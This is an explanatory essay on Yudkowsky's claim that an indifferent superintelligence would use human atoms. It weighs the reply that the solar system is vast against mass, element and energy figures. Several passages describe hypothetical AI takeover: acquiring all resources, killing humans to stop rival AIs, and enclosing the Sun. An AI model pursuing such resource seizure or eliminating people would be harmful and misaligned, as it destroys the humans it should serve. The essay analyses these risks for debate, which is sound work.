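# Earth's and humanity's share of the solar system's matter and energy, and the argument that an AI would use our atoms

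## What was the claim about atoms, and what is the reply from the size of the solar system?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the argument about atoms its best-known form in a 2008 book chapter. He wrote that a very powerful AI with no feelings about people could still destroy them, because their bodies consist of matter that it can put to other uses. A common reply is that the Sun and the other planets hold vastly more matter and energy than Earth does, and people make up a minute part of Earth, so an AI that could reach all of this would not need their matter.

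People on both sides of this dispute often merge the question of whether matter and energy are scarce for such an AI with the question of whether it cares what happens to people. Someone can think that matter is abundant and still expect an AI that doesn't care about people to take theirs. Expecting an AI to spare people out of fondness also doesn't require any view about how much matter is available.

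### Superintelligence, misalignment and indifference

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task, including engineering and strategy. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, define it similarly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), they mean a system that beats every human at almost every mental task and is smarter than all of humanity together. Such a system is hypothetical, though executives at some AI companies have said they plan to build one.

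MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) says that an AI behaves in a goal-oriented way if it persistently changes the world to bring about a particular long-term outcome. It does not need desires or emotions to do this. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which responds to every obstacle its opponent creates with a new plan for winning and never eases off out of fairness or mercy.

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its makers and other people want. An indifferent AI has goals that give no weight, for or against, to what happens to people. An AI could be misaligned without being indifferent if it sought human deaths for their own sake, or if it spent nearly everything on some strange project of its own but kept a faint preference for human survival. Yudkowsky's line about atoms describes an AI with no such preference, so an argument about that AI does not show what one that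 cares slightly would do.

### The passage of 2008

Yudkowsky (2008) published the line in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A draft had circulated since 2006. Before he mentions the atoms of the human body, he imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, so that one week gives it more than 19,000 years of thinking. It works out how proteins fold, orders custom biological molecules by courier, and uses them to develop molecular nanotechnology, machinery that handles matter atom by atom and can copy itself.

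Yudkowsky calls what the AI gains "rapid infrastructure", the means to act on the physical world on a large scale in a short time. He uses nanotechnology as the example partly because atoms are a ready supply of precise parts from which such machinery can multiply exponentially. He therefore first discusses atoms as general building material, well before he mentions human bodies. He acknowledges that the week-long route is speculative, and supposes that a smarter mind would find a better one.

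Yudkowsky argues that an AI with such power would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure, because it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. This would be fatal for people, he writes, unless the AI specifically considered how the new arrangement would affect existing patterns such as living things. He follows this with the famous line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He then adds that the AI would act so fast that it would have won before a person had finished deciding to act.

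In context, the line explains the sentence before it. The AI has power over all the matter in the solar system and rearranges it by a standard that does not take people into account, so people survive only by luck. Similarly, someone who melts down a whole chest of old coins for the silver destroys the rare ones along with the rest, however few they are.

The premises thus already include the size of the solar system. Yudkowsky names the whole of it as the material that the AI works on, and he nowhere suggests that the AI is short of anything. He gives little argument for the step from power over everything to use of everything, and the word he uses in the sentence is "can".

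The chapter's purpose partly explains this. Yudkowsky treats near-absolute power as a conservative assumption, just as an engineer designs a bridge for a heavier load than it is likely to carry. He argues that if an AI would harm people once it had unlimited power, its design is wrong however much power it turns out to have. That is a sensible rule for designers, but it is incomplete as a forecast, because an AI might have the power to dismantle Earth and find no sufficient reason to do it.

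### Bostrom's version

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, offered a reason based on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals call for many of the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources.

Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. He argues that in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if possible, to remove potential threats. People might be threats to it, and they are certainly physical resources. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes this passage in *Instrumental Convergence?* and connects it to Yudkowsky's line. Bostrom adds an explanation of why the AI would seek more matter, and a second reason for it to kill people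 that has nothing to do with what they are made of.

Soares explains the second motive in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. Taking people apart could be easier than guarding against that for ever. The mass of the planets has no bearing on this motive, so the reply from the size of the solar system can at most answer the half of Bostrom's sentence that concerns resources.

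Gallow doubts that half too, for a different reason. He distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what would be rational to pursue. He says that being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because the attempt would take up his time and might fail. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Repurposing your atoms would only delay the milk. Assuming that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, he finds no better than even odds that it makes the choices that promote resource acquisition.

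Fetching milk is a favourable example for Gallow because the task is small and ends within the hour. Computing the digits of pi never ends, and more resources would always allow more digits. But in both cases, the fact that an AI could use our atoms does not show that it would. To show that, one would also have to consider what taking them would require and what the AI could do instead.

### The reply from size

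The physicist Frank Tipler gave a cheerful version of the reply in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), written when the online magazine *Edge* asked scientists and writers about machines that think. Tipler argues that people can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into, so they "will leave the Earth, and never look back". He compares this to humans leaving the East African Rift Valley, where our species began and to which, he supposes, nobody wants to return.

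The comparison is less comforting than he intends. The people who left the Rift Valley settled and farmed almost every habitable region of the planet, and even after that expansion, people still live in the valley and use its land.

Tipler also gives reasons other than size. He expects AIs to be peaceful because science depends on a free and non-violent exchange of ideas, and he thinks minds that reject such an exchange could not adapt to space. He also expects people to join the AIs by copying their minds into computers, since the ageing Sun will eventually destroy the biosphere. But he acknowledges in passing that AIs may take apart the Moon and Mars, so a reader who doubts that they will be peaceful can only hope that they would spare Earth.

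The version popular among effective accelerationists ("e/acc"), a loose online movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible, relies more on the solar system's size. In 2024 Yudkowsky answered one of their posts on Twitter, and his thread is now on MIRI's site as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. By his account, the post rejected the idea that anyone could make an AI care about people, and argued only that superintelligences would have no use for Earth because the solar system has so much elsewhere. This summary comes from an opponent, but it usefully isolates the argument from size, which doesn't depend on kindness or trade.

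Yudkowsky compares the AI to a billionaire who will not give away even a trivial sum for a purpose he does not share. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. His next point does more to clarify the dispute: an AI that cared about people could keep them alive in a solar system far smaller than ours. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would sustain the whole species, and that is only a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. He says that an argument from size that ends with people safe therefore relies on the assumption that the AI cares about them.

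He also complains that his critics switch between two arguments, that the solar system is large and that AIs will love us as parents love their children. When he argues against one, they answer with the other.

The two points can still reasonably be combined, as the philosopher William MacAskill did in an online discussion in 2026. He accepts that an AI could use the atoms in our bodies for something else, but says we are "really not many atoms at all". In his view, the AI would still have a reason to take our atoms, but it would lose so little by sparing us that any tiny motive for keeping some people alive would be enough. His conclusion therefore concerns a misaligned AI that is not wholly indifferent to people, or that has some practical use for them. Yudkowsky's objection to the accelerationists does not apply to this argument, because MacAskill explicitly includes the motive that theirs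 lacked.

### Three readings of the claim

The sentence about atoms is so short that it can be read in at least three ways, and how well each of these replies works depends on the reading.

Most people who reply by pointing to the size of the solar system seem to think the claim is about scarcity, and that the AI needs our atoms because it would otherwise run short. If Yudkowsky had meant this, the reply would nearly settle the matter, because an AI with the Sun, Jupiter and the asteroids at its disposal would not run short without eight billion human bodies. Economists use "scarce" more broadly, for anything that someone wants more of than there is. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI faces scarcity in that sense however much it owns. But since it wants more matter of any kind, it has a reason to take every atom worth the effort of taking and no special reason to want ours.

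A second reading, the gain reading, is that the AI takes our atoms because it gains more from them than it uses up in taking them. This depends on the marginal gain, which is what an agent gains from one more unit of a resource, minus what it uses up to take it. Soares argues this way in his 2023 post. He imagines an objector who says that Earth holds very little energy compared with the rest of the universe, and asks why the AI would not mine asteroids instead. Soares answers that this is the wrong comparison, because the AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere (all living matter on Earth). It has to establish whether the biosphere yields more energy than harvesting it takes.

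If the argument is about what an AI would gain, our small share of the solar system's matter and energy makes that gain small, but a small gain can still be worth taking. The weak point is in the drawbacks of taking it, which Gallow's examples illustrate. These include delay and the loss of whatever else the same machinery could have been doing, and nobody can measure them for an AI that does not exist.

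A third reading, the habitat reading, takes "atoms" to mean everything that people live on, including land, sunlight, air and a tolerable climate. On this reading, the AI may never touch a human body. Soares gives the example of an AI that encloses the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of collectors that captures nearly all of its light. The biosphere then freezes and everyone dies, even though the AI had no use for their bodies. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who disputes much else in Soares's post, finds a nearer danger more plausible, that the by-products of very fast industrial growth would ruin Earth's climate.

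A comparison from the 2025 book fits this reading well. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) retells it, most people wish orangutans no harm and would rather they thrived, but people still destroy the orangutans' forest because they want the land for other purposes. The orangutans' prospects don't depend on how much they weigh.

The share to calculate also depends on how the claim is read. If the claim is that an AI would use our bodies, the relevant amount is the mass of humanity. If it would use the planet, the amount is the mass of Earth, which is many billions of times greater. If it would use sunlight, the amount is the light that Earth intercepts. All of these are small compared with the corresponding totals for the solar system, but the reply that "we are hardly any atoms" addresses only the claim about bodies.

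The 2008 passage does not support the scarcity reading. Its wording suits the gain reading, since atoms that the AI "can use for something else" have some value to it, and an AI working unopposed at such speed would need very little effort to collect them. The sentence before it suits the habitat reading at least as well. In that sentence, Yudkowsky describes the AI rearranging all matter without regard to biology, which would destroy the forests and the air at the same time as the people.

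### How Yudkowsky and Soares put it in 2025

The later book keeps the old argument but changes the emphasis. *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's severe review in the magazine *Asterisk*, quotes the central statement of the book's fifth chapter: a future full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to fulfil "strange alien purposes", so an AI with such purposes would not happen to bring one about. Collier similarly takes the sentence about atoms to mean that, whatever the AI wants, keeping people alive will not be the most efficient way to get it. She objects that the book treats the point as obvious and that its answers to objections could all have been written in 2008, as in fact they were. The later explanations are therefore a fair guide to the thinking behind the original sentence.

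The online supplement to the book, in its *Resources for Chapter 5*, lists the reply from size, "It's a big universe. Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?", among the questions that the printed chapter answers. Another page, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, considers an AI that cares about symmetry. People are symmetrical and make a great many wheels, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this would not lead the AI to treasure them, because it could rearrange a person's atoms into something more symmetrical and turn the atoms of human civilisation into factories that make symmetrical objects faster. Even an AI that specifically valued human symmetry would do better to clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using few resources. They conclude that people stay alive and well only if the AI cares about them at least a little, and they doubt that a little caring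 of the wrong sort would help.

This applies the gain reading to people's bodies and then to everything they have built. Other parts of the supplement are closer to the habitat reading. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* says the most likely outcome is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process. The book's three-chapter story of an AI takeover is similar. The AI starts on Earth, so it uses the planet before going after the larger resources beyond it. As Kraus summarises the story, the AI covers the planet with power plants and solar panels and then launches probes to take more of the universe.

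Kraus finds the book's case unproven. His three open questions are how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what might happen before anyone builds one. None of them concerns the size of the solar system.

The argument from efficiency does not by itself show that everyone dies. To illustrate alien purposes, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people do not happen to build houses with a prime number of stones. This explains why an indifferent AI would not set about creating happy people. But indifference alone gives it no reason to remove the people who already exist, just as a householder who cares nothing for prime numbers has no reason to knock out a stone when the count happens to be prime. In this account, people die because the AI has another use for the whole site where they live, and clearing it is easier than building around them.

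## How much of the solar system's matter is in Earth and in human bodies?

Almost all of the solar system's matter is in the Sun, and most of the rest is in Jupiter. Earth is the heaviest of the four rocky planets, but it accounts for only about three millionths of the total. The reply from size relies on figures like this one. But Earth's share ranges from three millionths to about half, depending on which of several reasonable totals we divide by.

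Astronomers know the planets' masses very precisely because each planet's gravity bends the paths of passing spacecraft and other planets. *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun* (Menichella, 2026) takes the masses from a model of planetary motion made at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A University of Rochester table that links to NASA's planetary fact sheets has the same values. The Sun's mass below comes from *Numbers about the solar system III*, a reference page from IMCCE, a French institute of celestial mechanics. *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt* (Pitjeva and Pitjev, 2018) estimates the masses of the two belts of small bodies, one between Mars and Jupiter and the other beyond Neptune. The last column gives masses in units of Earth's mass, 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms.

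| Body | Mass (kg) | Earth masses |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1.989 × 10³⁰ | 332,900 |
| Mercury | 3.30 × 10²³ | 0.055 |
| Venus | 4.87 × 10²⁴ | 0.815 |
| Earth | 5.97 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Moon | 7.35 × 10²² | 0.0123 |
| Mars | 6.42 × 10²³ | 0.107 |
| Asteroid belt | 2.39 × 10²¹ | 0.0004 |
| Jupiter | 1.898 × 10²⁷ | 317.8 |
| Saturn | 5.68 × 10²⁶ | 95.2 |
| Uranus | 8.68 × 10²⁵ | 14.5 |
| Neptune | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | 17.1 |
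| Kuiper belt | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.02 |

### Earth's share of different totals

Everything in the table adds up to about 333,400 Earth masses, so Earth's share of the whole system is 3 parts per million. The eight planets alone come to about 447 Earth masses, of which Earth is 0.22%. Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune make up more than 99% of the planets' mass. The four rocky planets and the Moon together have just under twice Earth's mass, so Earth makes up about half of that group. (Menichella prints 2.07 Earth masses for the rocky planets, but his figures for the four add up to 1.98.) Including the large and mid-sized moons of the giant planets, which are partly ice, lowers Earth's share only to about 48%.

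An AI that took Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon but left Earth alone would therefore get 0.99 Earth masses of rock and metal, about half of what it could have had. Earth is three parts per million of the available matter if the AI can use the Sun's matter as readily as solid ground, and about half if it cannot use the Sun or the giant planets at all. Both calculations are correct, so people who cite different shares disagree about what such an AI could do.

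The largest unknown in the solar system's mass is the Oort cloud, a distant reservoir of comets whose existence astronomers infer from the orbits of comets that fall in from it. Menichella estimates its mass at about 10 Earths but allows anything from 1 to 100. Even 100 Earth masses would leave Earth at 3 parts per million of the solar system's mass, and would lower its share of the mass outside the Sun only from 0.22% to 0.18%.

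### Could an AI just mine asteroids?

In his 2023 post, Soares imagined an objector asking why an AI would not mine asteroids instead of Earth. Asteroids contain very little matter compared with planets. They do have advantages as a source of material, since they consist largely of rock, metal and carbon compounds, their gravity is so weak that matter is easy to carry away, and nobody lives on them.

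Pitjeva and Pitjev estimated the asteroid belt's mass from its pull on the planets. They modelled the solar system with the 301 largest asteroids and used 180 moving points to represent the smaller ones. They adjusted the belt's mass, along with other unknowns, until the model fitted about 800,000 observations of planets and spacecraft from 1913 to 2015. The best observations, from probes around Mercury and Mars, are accurate to about a metre. They estimated the belt's mass at 0.0004008 Earth masses, with an uncertainty below 1%.

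The asteroid belt's mass is one part in 2,500 of Earth's and about 3% of the Moon's. Undiscovered asteroids are unlikely to change this estimate much, since the 301 largest hold more than 95% of the total. Estimates have come down since 1990, when one was more than four times as high.

Spread evenly over Earth's surface as rock with the density of granite, the whole asteroid belt would make a layer about 1.7 kilometres deep. That is nearly 300 million tonnes for every person alive, which is plenty for any project people now contemplate. An AI with a large but limited building programme could well find all the matter it needed there. But an AI that wanted as much matter as possible could use up the entire belt and still gain a whole Earth mass by using Earth too.

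The Kuiper belt has about fifty times the mass of the asteroid belt, but it is much farther away. Most of its known mass lies about 40 to 48 times as far from the Sun as Earth, whose average distance is about 150 million kilometres. Pitjeva and Pitjev describe its objects as frozen water, methane, ammonia and carbon dioxide around rocky interiors, so only part of its mass is rock and metal.

The Kuiper belt's mass is also harder to estimate. Astronomers who count its objects have to work out each one's size from faint reflected sunlight. *The Luminosity Function of Ultra-Faint Trans-Neptunian Objects Detected by JWST* (2026) uses a formula in which the estimated mass rises with the sixth power of the assumed distance, so a 5% error in distance changes the mass by about a third. It puts the "cold" part of the belt, where orbits are nearly circular and flat, at about 0.01 Earth masses. *The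 hot main Kuiper belt size distribution from OSSOS* (2023) gives only 0.002 Earth masses for much the same population, but says such masses are uncertain by a factor of three. It also cites a 2020 estimate of 0.061 Earth masses for the whole belt.

The highest of these recent figures is only 6% of Earth's mass. Comets could supply several Earth masses if Menichella's central estimate for the Oort cloud is right. But the cloud extends from roughly 2,000 to 100,000 astronomical units from the Sun, and sunlight takes more than a year and a half to reach its outer edge.

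### What the matter is made of

Total mass overstates how much building material the Sun and giant planets contain. Most of the matter outside the rocky planets is hydrogen and helium. Hydrogen could fuel fusion reactors, but computers, motors and solar collectors need elements such as silicon, iron, copper and carbon. An AI might eventually learn to fuse hydrogen into heavier elements in bulk, as stars do. Until then, a fairer comparison counts only elements heavier than helium.

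The Sun has by far the largest stock of elements heavier than helium. Its outer layer is roughly three-quarters hydrogen and one-quarter helium by mass, with heavier elements making up only about 1.4%. If that share were the same throughout, the Sun would contain about 4,700 Earth masses of heavier elements, more than ten times the mass of all the planets combined.

Astronomers still disagree about that percentage. According to *The Chemical Composition of the Sun* (2025), two independent groups using similar methods have reached different answers, and the higher values agree better with evidence about the Sun's interior. The dispute hardly matters here, because a percentage one-fifth higher would still give about 5,600 Earth masses.

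Much of this stock is oxygen, which is already plentiful in ordinary rock, so iron is a stricter test. *Solar chemical composition* (Amarsi and Grevesse, 2026) models one of the dark lines that iron leaves in sunlight by assuming about 29 iron atoms for every million hydrogen atoms. If that ratio held across the whole Sun, the Sun would contain roughly 390 Earth masses of iron. Earth is about one-third iron, so it contains less than a thousandth as much.

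The giant planets are harder to assess because no probe has reached their deep interiors. Researchers infer Jupiter's composition largely from its gravity, which NASA's Juno spacecraft has mapped in detail. To do this, they need an equation of state, which gives the density of hydrogen and helium at a given pressure and temperature. Equations of state are least certain at the pressures found in much of Jupiter's interior.

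Estimates of the mass of heavier elements in Jupiter therefore vary widely. *Giant Planets from the Inside-Out* (2022), a review, gives a range of about 8 to 46 Earth masses. *Jupiter's inhomogeneous envelope* (2022) gives 11 to 30, depending on the equation used. The models in *Study of Jupiter's Interior* (2024) give 23.5 to 25.5, or about 8% of the planet's mass. Most results in *Jupiter's interior from Juno* (2023) lie between 12 and 33, but these are lower limits because the interior may be warmer than the models assume. Warmer gas is less dense, so Jupiter would need more heavy material to match its measured mass.

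Saturn's figure is much more certain, at 19.1 Earth masses give or take one, because data from the Cassini spacecraft let researchers use the planet's oscillations as well as its gravity. *Formation of Giant Planets* (2025) describes a core of about 55 Earth masses in which rock and ice are mixed with a great deal of hydrogen and helium, so an AI would have to dig through the planet's outer layers and then separate the useful elements from the gas.

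Uranus and Neptune together have 31.6 times Earth's mass. Planetary scientists think that both consist mostly of rock and compounds such as water and methane, but the proportions are uncertain. The table below therefore gives their whole mass as an upper limit.

| Store | Elements heavier than helium (Earth masses) | Main obstacle to using them |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | At most 0.0004 | Many separate bodies, and little matter in total |
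| Moon, Mercury and Mars | 0.175 | Distance from Earth, and moderate gravity |
| Venus | 0.815 | A surface at about 480 °C under a thick atmosphere |
| Earth | 1 | Strong gravity for a rocky planet, if the matter is for use elsewhere |
| Kuiper belt | At most about 0.02 on the 2018 estimate | Distance, and a high proportion of ice |
| Uranus and Neptune | At most 31.6 | Deep atmospheres and great distance |
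| Saturn | About 19 | A core mixed with hydrogen and helium |
| Jupiter | About 8 to 46 | Great depth, and the strongest gravity of any planet |
| Sun | About 4,700 | A concentration of 1.4% in gas at thousands of degrees |

Earth's share is larger when only heavier elements are counted. Earth has about 3.4% of the planets' heavier elements if Jupiter has as little as 8 Earth masses of them and Uranus and Neptune have none, and about 1% with the highest figures for all three. Both shares are several times the 0.22% that Earth makes up of the planets' total mass. Including the Sun's heavier elements lowers Earth's share to about 0.02%, or one part in 5,000, which is still about seventy times its share of the solar system's total mass (three parts per million).

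How much matter a body holds is a poor guide to how soon an AI could use it. The largest stores would be the hardest to extract, and solid ground on the rocky planets is much easier to mine than the inside of a star. Matter is also harder to lift away from larger bodies. Escaping Jupiter from the top of its atmosphere requires a speed of 59.5 kilometres per second, compared with 11.2 from Earth's surface and 4.3 from Mercury's.

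### Human bodies

The choice of total doesn't change the conclusion for human bodies. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated how much carbon each major group of living things contains. They used carbon because the proportion of water varies between kinds of organism. They found that people contain about 0.06 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon, out of roughly 550 gigatonnes in all living things.

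Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, later put the total mass of human bodies at about 390 million tonnes. That is just under 50 kilograms for each of about eight billion people, which is plausible for a population that includes children. It also agrees with the earlier estimate when converted to carbon. About two-thirds of the body is water, so Greenspoon and colleagues divide by three to get dry mass, then by two because about half of the dry mass is carbon. The result is 65 million tonnes of carbon, or 0.065 gigatonnes.

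*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a follow-up from the same research group, puts the combined mass of people and domesticated mammals at about 1,100 million tonnes. The 2023 paper put people and livestock at about 1,020 million tonnes, so the newer total gives no reason to revise the human figure much.

MacAskill's remark that we are not many atoms at all understates how small our share is. If humanity's total mass is 390 million tonnes, human bodies make up about one part in 15 trillion of Earth's mass and about one part in five billion billion of the solar system's. Even the asteroid belt, though much less massive than a planet, has about six billion times the mass of humanity.

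Human bodies contain nothing unusually valuable that would make these comparisons misleading. They are made mainly of oxygen, carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen, which are all common. Of these, carbon would be the strongest reason for an AI to want our bodies in particular, since most rock contains little of it. But plants hold about 7,500 times as much carbon as people do, according to Bar-On and colleagues' figures, and termites alone hold about 0.05 gigatonnes, nearly as much as humanity.

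The air is an even larger source of carbon. Carbon dioxide makes up about 425 parts per million of the atmosphere, and each part per million contains about 2.1 gigatonnes of carbon, so the total is roughly 900 gigatonnes. Human bodies contain about 1/14,000 as much. An AI could draw carbon from the air wherever it had a factory, though removing a large part of it would starve plants and eventually the people who eat them.

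The water in all human bodies would fill about a quarter of a cubic kilometre, while the oceans hold more than 1.3 billion cubic kilometres. Granite with the same mass as humanity would fill about 0.14 cubic kilometres, or a cube about 520 metres on each side. An AI could get that much granite from a single large quarry. Granite would be a poor source of carbon but a good source of silicon and aluminium.

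### Where scarcity is still arguable

Even an AI that never left Earth would therefore not run short of matter without our bodies. The air, the oceans and ordinary rock contain far more of every element in the human body than all people combined do.

Scarcity is a more plausible reason for an AI to use Earth than to use human bodies. Earth contains half of the rocky material in the inner solar system, so an AI that could use only solid bodies would give up a lot by leaving it alone. This might not matter to an AI with a limited goal, since the other half would be more than it could use. But an AI with an unlimited goal, like Bostrom's pi-calculator, would still want Earth.

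The case weakens considerably if the AI can extract heavier elements from the giant planets, and almost disappears if it can extract them from the Sun. Anyone who says Earth's matter is scarce has to argue that the AI could take a planet apart but would find the larger stores too difficult or too slow to use. That range of ability is narrow but not absurd, because rock on a cool surface is much easier to work than a trace of iron in hot gas. An AI might also pass through that range as it becomes more powerful, and want Earth's matter during that time even if it would later have other sources.

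Living things contain hardly any of the matter such an AI would want. Their carbon makes up only about one part in 11 billion of Earth's mass, and nearly all the rest of the planet is the rock and iron beneath them. People would be in danger because they live on top of the rock and iron the AI would use.

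## How much of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, and how much is stored in living things?

Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Its share of the solar system's mass is several thousand times larger, at three parts per million. Living things store chemical energy, mostly in wood. An AI that burned every plant and animal would get about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in 31 hours.

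Both sides of the dispute rely on figures like these. Soares and MacAskill each give one in passing, and both numbers need some correction.

### Earth's share of sunlight

The Sun shines almost equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled as far as Earth, it has spread over an enormous sphere whose radius is one astronomical unit (AU), the average distance from Earth to the Sun. Earth blocks the light that would have passed through a disc as wide as the planet. If R is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, its share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

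πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)²

*Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (International Astronomical Union, 2015) gives Earth's equatorial radius (R) as 6,378.1 kilometres and the astronomical unit (d) as about 149.6 million kilometres. R ÷ 2d is therefore about 2.13 × 10⁻⁵, and its square is 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky used the same figure in his 2024 thread. He got it from OpenAI's o1 model and checked only its rough size, but it is correct. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology also gives 0.000000045% on its page *The Solar Constant*.

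The Sun's total power output, or luminosity, is 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth intercepts 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 174,000 terawatts (trillions of watts). Both figures come from satellite measurements of sunlight at Earth's distance, which average 1,361 watts per square metre. Multiplying that average by the area of Earth's disc gives the power Earth intercepts. The measurements are accurate to about one watt per square metre. Earth's slightly oval orbit makes more difference, because it brings the planet about 3% closer to the Sun in January than in July, so the power Earth intercepts varies by about 7% over the year.

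This is the light that arrives at the top of the atmosphere. Earth reflects about 30% of it back into space, and a little more than half reaches the ground.

If we count only the light that falls on planets, Earth's share of sunlight, like its share of matter, depends heavily on which total we divide by. The eight planets together intercept about four parts per billion of the Sun's output. Earth gets roughly a tenth of that, and about a quarter of what falls on the rocky planets and the Moon. Mercury is much smaller than Earth but catches almost as much light because it is so much closer to the Sun. An AI that could build only on solid ground would therefore give up a lot of sunlight by leaving Earth alone, but one that could put collectors in open space could also use the light that misses the planets, which is nearly all of the Sun's output.

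### How much energy civilisation uses

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), 1.7% more than in 2024. The International Energy Agency's figure is 655 exajoules, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). The figures probably differ because the two organisations count firewood and other traditional fuels differently. Averaged over the year, they are equivalent to 19 and 21 terawatts. Earth receives as much energy from the Sun in about an hour as civilisation uses in a year.

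MacAskill wrote that all of current civilisation needs about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources. If he meant the Sun's output, that would be 38 terawatts, nearly twice what people use, so one part in 20 trillion is closer. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because it overstates how much energy people need. If energy use kept growing at last year's rate, his figure would be right in about 40 years.

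*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021), an undergraduate paper from the University of Edinburgh, puts humanity's energy use in 2019 at 18.5 terawatts, which is about one part in 21 trillion of the Sun's output. Smith calculated that perfectly efficient collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun would need an area of 13,500 square kilometres to supply this, slightly less than the area of Northern Ireland.

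Energy statistics cover fuel and electricity but not the sunlight that warms the planet and grows its crops. Earth receives nearly 9,000 times as much power from the Sun as people get from fuel and electricity, and without that sunlight the oceans would freeze. One part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output is therefore enough to run our machines but not to keep Earth habitable in its present form. An AI that left an opening for Earth in a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around the Sun, would give up something closer to the full share that reaches Earth, one part in 2.2 billion.

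MacAskill also said that the human species could survive on a tiny fraction of what civilisation uses. This is true of human metabolism. Yudkowsky estimates that everyone's bodies together use 800 gigawatts, which is one part in 480 trillion of the Sun's output. His estimate may be slightly high, since *Life's Energy and Information* gives a typical human power of 1.5 watts per kilogram, or about 600 gigawatts for humanity's 390 million tonnes.

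But people get that energy from food, and crops rarely turn more than about 1% of the sunlight they receive into anything edible. Feeding everyone this way takes at least 60 to 80 terawatts of sunlight, three or four times the power civilisation uses as fuel and electricity. For MacAskill's tiny fraction to be enough, an AI would have to keep far fewer people alive or make their food without plants. His remark is consistent with both, because he was talking about the survival of the species, but neither would reassure most people alive today.

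### Energy in living things

*Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) compares Earth to a battery that plants have charged very slowly with sunlight and people are now draining quickly. It estimates the charge at about 1.9 × 10²² joules by multiplying the carbon in all living things, about 550 billion tonnes, by 35 billion joules per tonne.

The carbon total matches Bar-On and colleagues' later survey, and the energy per tonne of carbon is reasonable. Dry wood releases 18 to 20 million joules per kilogram when it burns, and about half its mass is carbon, so wood containing a tonne of carbon releases slightly more than 35 billion joules.

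Earth receives 1.9 × 10²² joules of sunlight in 31 hours, and the Sun emits that much in 50 millionths of a second. Schramski and colleagues estimate that living things held more energy two thousand years ago than they do now, because people had not yet cleared so much forest. That earlier total was about 3.5 × 10²² joules, which is still only 56 hours of Earth's sunlight.

| Store or yearly amount | Energy (joules) | Time for Earth to receive as much sunlight | Time for the Sun to emit as much |
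|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation's energy use in 2025 | 6.0 to 6.6 × 10²⁰ | About 1 hour | Under 2 millionths of a second |
| Photosynthesis in a year | 2 × 10²¹ | 3 hours | 5 millionths of a second |
| All living things | 1.9 × 10²² | 31 hours | 50 millionths of a second |
| Recoverable fossil fuels | At most 4 × 10²² | 2.7 days | 100 millionths of a second |
| Recoverable nuclear fuels | About 5 × 10²³ | 33 days | 1.3 thousandths of a second |

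The figures for photosynthesis and for fossil and nuclear fuels also come from Schramski and colleagues. They count fuel as "recoverable" if people can now extract it at a profit, so an AI with better machinery could get more. They leave out the carbon in soils because it is too dispersed to use as fuel, though soils hold nearly three times as much carbon as living things do.

Plants hold about 450 of the 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things, and most of that is in wood. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* treats 90% of plant carbon as non-living wood. An AI seeking the biosphere's energy would therefore get most of it from wood and very little from animals. It would do best to burn the wood on Earth, where the air supplies the oxygen. Burning all living matter would use only about 0.1% of the oxygen in the air, but a spacecraft carrying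 wood as fuel would also have to carry more than two and a half tonnes of oxygen for every tonne of carbon.

### Soares's factor of ten

In his 2023 post, Soares said that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on a square metre. He added that he was giving the figure from memory and had not done the calculation for years.

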